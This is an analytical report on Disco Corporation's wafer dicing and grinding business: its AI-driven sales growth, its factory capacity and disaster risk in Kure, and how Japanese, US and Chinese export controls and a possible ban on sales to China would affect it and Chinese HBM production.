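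Sales of machines and consumables both rose to record levels that spring. TechNews' *AI 加持 晶圓切割機廠 DISCO 出貨額衝歷史新高* (2026) attributes both increases to generative AI. The records suggest that chipmakers are using the new machines, because sales of blades and wheels would probably lag behind if customers were ordering machines well ahead of need and leaving some idle. However, the sales figures are yen totals for all customers, so some customers may still have idle machines.

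### Can the factories keep up?

Disco makes its products at three plants in Japan. Two are in Kure, where the company began, and one is in Chino, Nagano Prefecture.

| Plant | Products | Regular employees | Temporary employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kure, Hiroshima | Consumables | 151 | 418 |
| Kuwabata, Hiroshima | Machines and consumables | 894 | 1,010 |
| Chino, Nagano | Machines and motors | 360 | 267 |

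Disco's chronology lists no new production building since the Kuwabata extension in August 2021. Most of the 72% increase in sales has come since then, from the buildings it already had, although the last extensions, at Chino and Kuwabata, presumably had spare room when they opened. More than half of the workers at the three plants are temporary, which should make it easier to raise output in a boom and cut it in a slump.

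Disco makes its main parts in-house and, where it can, builds its own production equipment. It says this protects it from changes in suppliers' delivery times. It still buys raw materials and other parts, and it lists shortages of these as a risk. At the end of March 2026 it held ¥59.2 billion of materials and supplies. Its cost of sales for the year was ¥130.4 billion, so the stock would cover more than five months of production if Disco held the right items.

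Disco does not yet appear to have reached the limit of its factory capacity. The parent company's shipments rose from ¥98.1 billion in January–March 2026 to ¥116.5 billion in April–June, according to Eastmoney's *受AI市场需求拉动 日本晶圆切割设备龙头迪思科4至6月出货额创新高* (2026). To ship 19% more than in the previous quarter, Disco must have had either spare capacity or finished machines in stock. In spring 2025 it also delivered some machines earlier than planned, which would be hard with a long order queue and no spare capacity.

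Contract liabilities, roughly what customers have paid before Disco can count the sale, also give little sign that the order backlog is growing fast. They rose by 14% during FY2025, only slightly faster than shipments. However, they are a poor substitute for backlog figures, because some customers may pay nothing until they accept a machine.

However, the briefing in the first half of 2026 included a warning that busy manufacturing conditions could last for about a year, most likely at Disco's own plants. A busy factory may still deliver everything on time. Shipment figures count only the machines Disco delivered, so they don't show whether customers had to wait. Showing that Disco is a bottleneck would require evidence of lengthening delivery times, or of a chipmaker whose memory or packaging lines are idle because it lacks a saw or grinder. Rising shipments and high profits are not enough,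 since a supplier with plenty of capacity would have them too.

### The new buildings

Disco is building a fourth plant, Gohara, also in Kure, to make both machines and consumables. It will cost ¥35.9 billion. Work began in February 2026, and Disco plans to finish in April 2028. A new research building at Haneda in Tokyo will cost ¥12.8 billion and is due in December 2027, but it will not produce machines for customers.

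Disco gives no figure for the capacity Gohara will add. It says the main aims of both projects are to keep the business running in an emergency and to make work more efficient, though both will also increase capacity. Disco's existing plants have a combined book value of ¥75.5 billion, and Gohara costs almost half that. This comparison exaggerates Gohara's size because depreciation has reduced the book value of the older buildings, but it is clearly a large addition.

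The Gohara plant will open late for the present boom. If shipments kept growing by 22% a year, they would be about 50% higher in spring 2028 than in spring 2026, and Disco would have to handle nearly all of that increase in its existing plants. Some of the growth would come from higher prices, as it has in the past, and demand may slow. If it doesn't, a shortage of Disco's machines would be most likely in the months before Gohara opens.

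Disco could afford to build factories faster. In FY2025 its operations brought in ¥133.5 billion of cash, and it put ¥100 billion into time deposits, almost three times the cost of Gohara. Its capital spending that year was ¥32.7 billion, including first payments of ¥10.3 billion for Gohara and ¥3.6 billion for Haneda. Disco may have chosen not to build faster because it expects no serious shortage, or because it fears being left with empty factories in the next chip downturn. It warns in its securities report that customers can freeze investment or cut production when demand drops.

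### The risk of a disaster in Kure

The Gohara plant will add capacity but do little to spread the risk of a local disaster, because it is in Kure, like two of Disco's three existing plants. Those two employ 80% of the people at Disco's production sites. The third plant, Chino, could keep making machines if Kure were cut off, but Disco lists consumables production only at the two existing Kure plants.

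Disco says it can make all its machines and consumables in buildings with seismic isolation, which separates a building from the shaking ground during an earthquake. Isolation doesn't protect the roads and water pipes outside, however. In July 2018, floods cut the water supply to Disco's Kure plant and disrupted transport around the city, though Disco says it still met its obligations to customers.

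In a longer stoppage, chipmakers would have to postpone expansion because they could not get new machines. Their existing machines would keep running until stocks of blades and wheels ran out, and would then stop unless the chipmakers could switch to another supplier's blades and wheels and find settings that worked.

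## Chinese customers and export controls

Disco's sales to customers in China were ¥135.0 billion in FY2025, or 31% of the group's total, according to the regional table in its securities report. That table counts only outside customers and sorts them by location, so it is a better guide than the sales of Disco's Chinese sales company, which were ¥126.0 billion, or about 29% of the total. The sales company's figure may include sales to other Disco companies, and it leaves out anything that Chinese plants bought through other offices.

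| Customer's location | FY2024 | FY2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | ¥125.4 billion | ¥135.0 billion | +8% |
| Taiwan | ¥74.4 billion | ¥117.4 billion | +58% |
| Japan | ¥41.0 billion | ¥45.6 billion | +11% |
| Rest of Asia | ¥33.9 billion | ¥44.1 billion | +30% |
| Americas | ¥48.4 billion | ¥34.9 billion | −28% |
| South Korea | ¥42.3 billion | ¥33.1 billion | −22% |
| Europe | ¥27.9 billion | ¥26.8 billion | −4% |

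The ¥135.0 billion covers sales to all customers in China, including foreign-owned plants. Samsung and SK hynix make memory there, and TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. The Chinese-owned customers include packaging contractors and makers of power chips, phone chips and sensors, all of which thin and cut wafers. Disco gives no breakdown by owner or type of chip, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total comes from Chinese AI hardware. The share is probably small, since AI chips are a small part of China's chip output.

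The growth figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Sales in Taiwan, where TSMC packages AI processors, accounted for nearly all of the group's net growth, while sales in China rose slowly. But sales in South Korea, home of SK hynix and Samsung, fell by 22% in a year when Disco reported strong demand for HBM. Memory makers' purchases of machines rise and fall sharply, so one year's regional total is a poor measure of what they need.

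Disco's risk section mentions neither China nor export controls. It refers only to "laws and government regulation", in a closing list that also includes wars, natural disasters and product defects.

### Japanese controls

On 23 July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment and related technology. The rules apply to every destination, but Japan adopted them after talks with the United States and the Netherlands about restricting exports to China. They cover three kinds of machine for cleaning, eleven for deposition, one for annealing, four for lithography, three for etching and one for testing, the six processes listed in Deloitte's *Global Trade Advisory Alert* (2023). None of the 23 is a grinder or a dicing saw.

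In early 2025 Japan drafted changes that would add advanced chips, lithography equipment and the cryocoolers used in quantum computers to its export control list, according to *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* (Negishi, 2025). Disco makes none of these products. Japan also keeps a list of foreign organisations that it suspects of links to weapons programmes, and exports to them may need a licence whatever the product.

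In August 2026, social media posts claimed that Japan had imposed new controls on chip equipment, including Disco's, from 1 August. Disco (2026) replied in a notice on 3 August that Japanese controls take effect only when the government promulgates the ordinances and the economy ministry, METI, gives public notice, and that it had found neither. A day later, Disco's second notice (2026) reported that METI had confirmed this. The rumour was false, but people evidently found such controls plausible.

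### How far American rules reach

The United States has gone further than Japan. In December 2024 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which restricted exports of HBM itself, added chipmaking tools to the control list and set stricter terms for named Chinese companies.

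Category 3B991 on the US export control list closely matches Disco's work. According to the eCFR, the US government's online copy of federal regulations, it includes equipment specially designed for processing the backs of wafers thinner than 100 µm and then separating them. It also covers specially designed parts and accessories, which could include some blades and wheels. But a machine falls into this category only if no stricter one applies, and the category carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not require a licence for ordinary sales to China. The entry is older than the AI controls, and the United States used the same wording in its 2022 sanctions on Russia.

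Grinders appear to fall in the basic category, but the US applies stricter controls to the machines used just before and after grinding in HBM production. One entry covers etchers that make the holes for TSVs, if they remove more than 7 µm of silicon a minute, keep the depth even to within 2% across the wafer and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Another covers etchers for the TSV reveal, which are defined partly by their ability to correct for uneven thickness left by grinding.

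American law can apply to a machine built in Japan through foreign direct product rules, which cover certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. The December 2024 rule extended them to chip equipment containing chips that could not be made without American technology, and almost any modern machine contains such chips. A companion rule marked some Chinese companies with a "Footnote 5", which widens the range of foreign goods that need an American licence when those companies are involved. But as issued, the main rule exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and several other allies, so it put pressure on Tokyo to act but did not stop Disco's exports from Japan.

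American rules also generally do not stop Disco from sending staff to service machines in China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted what American citizens and residents may do to support advanced chip production there, but in October 2023 it exempted those who work for companies based in Japan and many other allied countries.

American rules can also affect Japanese companies indirectly. RIETI's *The ripple beyond borders* (2025) presents research by Kazunobu Hayakawa and Keiko Ito, which found that US controls on Huawei affected Japanese suppliers' exports to China. If a Chinese packaging plant loses access to a controlled etcher, it may also cancel its order for the grinder it planned to use alongside it.

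The latest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for five more countries and tightens the checks on chip factories and packagers. Its summary does not mention chipmaking tools. Its main effect on Disco may be to give Chinese companies another reason to want chips made in China.

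| Rule | Grinders and dicing saws | Blades, wheels and servicing |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, July 2023 | Not among the 23 kinds | Not covered |
| Japan, 2025 draft | Not among the additions | Not covered |
| US, December 2024 | Basic category; stricter for named buyers, with Japan exempt | Some parts in the basic category; limits on American staff generally exempt Japanese companies |
| US, November 2026 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

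### What Chinese memory makers need

The American ban on HBM exports made Chinese HBM more valuable, because AI processors designed in China still need memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the obvious candidate to supply it. In August 2026, CXMT sued the US government over its inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies said to support the Chinese military, a link CXMT denies (Toyo Keizai Online, *｢中国軍と関係はない｣…中国メモリー大手CXMTが｢中国軍支援企業リスト｣への掲載を不服として米政府を提訴*, 2026). The list mainly restricts Pentagon purchases and does not itself bar Disco from selling to CXMT.

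A Chinese HBM maker has to trim, grind and separate DRAM wafers as SK hynix does, and its packaging partner has to grind resin and thin the interposers. But taller stacks are harder to make because they need thinner dies. An 8-high stack of the HBM3E generation or earlier allows up to 80 µm per level, compared with 55 µm in a 12-high one. A company that starts with shorter stacks can use less capable grinders, and has time to improve them before it needs thinner dies.

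It also needs few machines. Suppose a grinder thins only five DRAM wafers an hour and runs for 6,000 hours a year. At 400 good dies per wafer, its 30,000 wafers would yield 12 million dies, enough for 187,500 accelerators with eight 8-high stacks each. Even if the actual output were a tenth of that, about 53 grinders could thin the DRAM for a million accelerators in a year. Grinding the base dies, interposers and resin would take more machines, but still a modest number.

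No public count exists of the Disco machines already in China, but the number must be large. Chinese plants bought ¥260 billion of machines, consumables and services from Disco over FY2024 and FY2025. If half of that was for machines averaging ¥100 million each, the plants received about 1,300 in two years. Most are presumably doing ordinary work, and many could not grind DRAM wafers evenly enough. Still, a government determined to make HBM could probably find several dozen suitable grinders in the country's factories.

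For new machines, Chinese companies could turn to domestic suppliers such as Hwatsing for grinders and GL Tech for saws. These machines could be useful without matching Disco's. If poor grinding or cutting left hidden cracks in 3% of dies, it would ruin 24% of 8-high stacks (1 − 0.97⁹). A Chinese company that has state support and cannot import HBM might accept that loss, though SK hynix never would.

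### Beijing's promotion of local tools

China has wanted its own chip industry for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security says Beijing orders and pays domestic companies to build one that does not rely on foreign suppliers, and funds local toolmakers in response to American controls. The bureau is arguing for those controls, but sales figures support it on this point. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the combined sales in China of Japan's five largest chip-equipment makers fell by 10% in the year to March 2026. Nikkei attributed the decline, their first, to Beijing's support for domestic industry.

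Disco is one of the five, yet its sales in China rose by 8% that year, so the other four's combined sales there must have fallen by more than 10%. Chinese companies may have found grinders and dicing saws harder to replace than other tools. Customers may also have bought early because they feared a ban, in which case some of the sales would otherwise have come in later years. Or Chinese packaging plants may have been expanding. The figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show no sign so far that local rivals are displacing Disco.

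### Chinese trade measures

China has also begun using trade measures against Japan, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films on chips, have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2% since 8 September 2026 (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). China calls the measure provisional while it investigates whether Japanese companies sold the gas too cheaply. Disco does not sell the gas, but a similar duty on Japanese saws would directly help Chinese toolmakers.

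China's own export controls could also affect Disco's supplies. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). The first 20 are in effect barred from buying rare earths and other strategic goods from China, according to Toyo Keizai Online's *中国商務省が｢軍民両用物資｣の輸出規制対象に日本企業･団体20を追加…レアアースなど中国からの輸出不可能に* (2026), which links the move to Chinese concern about Japan's military build-up. Disco buys mainly from suppliers in Japan, so a ban on those suppliers could affect it even if it were never listed itself. Disco also makes its own motors, and precision motors often contain rare-earth magnets.

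China's controls on diamond exports may matter more. In October 2025 China announced controls on fine synthetic diamond powder and some diamond tools, then suspended them until 10 November 2026 as part of a truce with the United States. China produces most of the world's synthetic diamond. If it enforced the controls against Japan, Disco's blades and wheels could become more expensive or scarcer everywhere, including in the factories that make HBM for Nvidia. Disco's stocks of materials might give it a few months to find other suppliers.

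*Navigating Global Export Control Challenges*, a law firm's briefing (Gergonet, Ito et al., 2025), describes both the United States and China as using export controls for leverage in negotiations. China would probably respond to any Japanese ban on Disco's exports by using its own export controls in this way.

### What would happen if Disco stopped selling to China

If Japan banned all of Disco's sales to China, deliveries of new machines would stop first. Packaging plants under construction would open late or with fewer lines, and companies would bid for used machines. HBM production would suffer less than one might expect from the size of those sales, because it needs few grinders and manufacturers could take them from other work.

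The machines already in China would keep running. Their recipes are stored in the factory, and Disco would have no obvious way to withdraw them.

Blades and wheels would run out next, and this shortage would be the most harmful effect of a full ban. Every Disco saw and grinder needs them, whether it works on AI chips or washing-machine controllers. Factories would then have to switch to other suppliers' blades, as they would in a long stoppage at Kure. How soon would depend on their stocks, which they could build up if governments discussed the ban for months beforehand. Dicing blades are also easy to smuggle, since each is a thin ring a few centimetres across.

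The loss of servicing would take effect more gradually. Spindles wear, sensors drift and lasers lose power, so machines would become less accurate before they failed. Laser saws would probably deteriorate before blade saws because their optics are harder to replace. Disco's Chinese company does maintenance as well as sales, so a ban would have to cover spare parts and technical help inside China as well as goods leaving Japan. Local engineers who know the machines could keep many of them running with parts from idle ones.

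Disco could directly lose at most its ¥135.0 billion of yearly sales in China. Production costs are about 30% of sales, so if Disco cut production to match but left research and other overheads unchanged, its operating profit would fall by roughly ¥95 billion, or half. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because foreign-owned plants might get exemptions and Disco could sell some of the machines to customers elsewhere while AI demand lasts. A ban limited to Chinese HBM makers would reduce revenue far less, by about 3% if they accounted for a tenth of Disco's sales in China.

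Which suppliers replaced Disco would depend on how Japan wrote the ban. If it covered a type of machine, Tokyo Seimitsu would be barred too, and most of the orders would go to Chinese suppliers. If it named only Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu would be the first to benefit. For ordinary cutting, Chinese saws could replace many of Disco's within months, though with some loss of quality. Replacing its grinders for thin DRAM wafers would take longer, perhaps two or three years, because memory makers are slow to qualify new suppliers even when they want to. A ban would shorten that time because they could no longer buy from Disco.

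### Whether to control these tools

American supporters of tighter controls have generally argued about chip equipment as a whole. In September 2023, after Huawei released a phone with an unexpectedly advanced Chinese processor, Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who led the House committee on China, suggested blocking all technology exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC (Fortune, 2023). Experts thought SMIC might have made the processor with older equipment, and other politicians and think tanks wanted to extend the controls to older chips. By their reasoning, if China can make advanced products with tools that nobody thought worth controlling, leaving Disco's grinders off the list is a gap. The case for controlling grinders is stronger for HBM than for processors, because the United States already bans exports of the finished memory and of some tools used to make it.

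Chinese experts quoted by Global Times argue that Japan's restrictions backfire by handing the market to Chinese toolmakers. Global Times is state media and has a strong interest in discouraging controls, but the incentive it describes is real. Chinese factories that can buy from Disco have little reason to spend months qualifying a local grinder. A ban would give Hwatsing and GL Tech guaranteed customers, and test results from those customers would help the two companies build the experience that now protects Disco.

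The Bureau of Industry and Security supports controls but says it designs them to affect advanced chips without significantly disrupting global commercial supply chains. Controls on grinders and saws would be hard to design this way. Wafer thickness is a poor way to identify AI hardware, because makers of flash memory and power chips also grind wafers well below 100 µm, and a limit of 50 µm would still cover flash memory. A rule based on evenness after grinding might distinguish HBM work better, but the same machine can produce different results with different wheels and settings.

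Controlling sales to named HBM makers and their packaging partners would therefore do less damage to ordinary chipmaking than banning whole types of machine. But it would also be easier to evade, because an unlisted contractor could buy a grinder and use it to thin wafers for a listed company. To have much effect, the controls would need to cover grinding wheels, parts and servicing as well as machines, and Japan would need to impose them before the HBM makers had bought the few dozen grinders they need.
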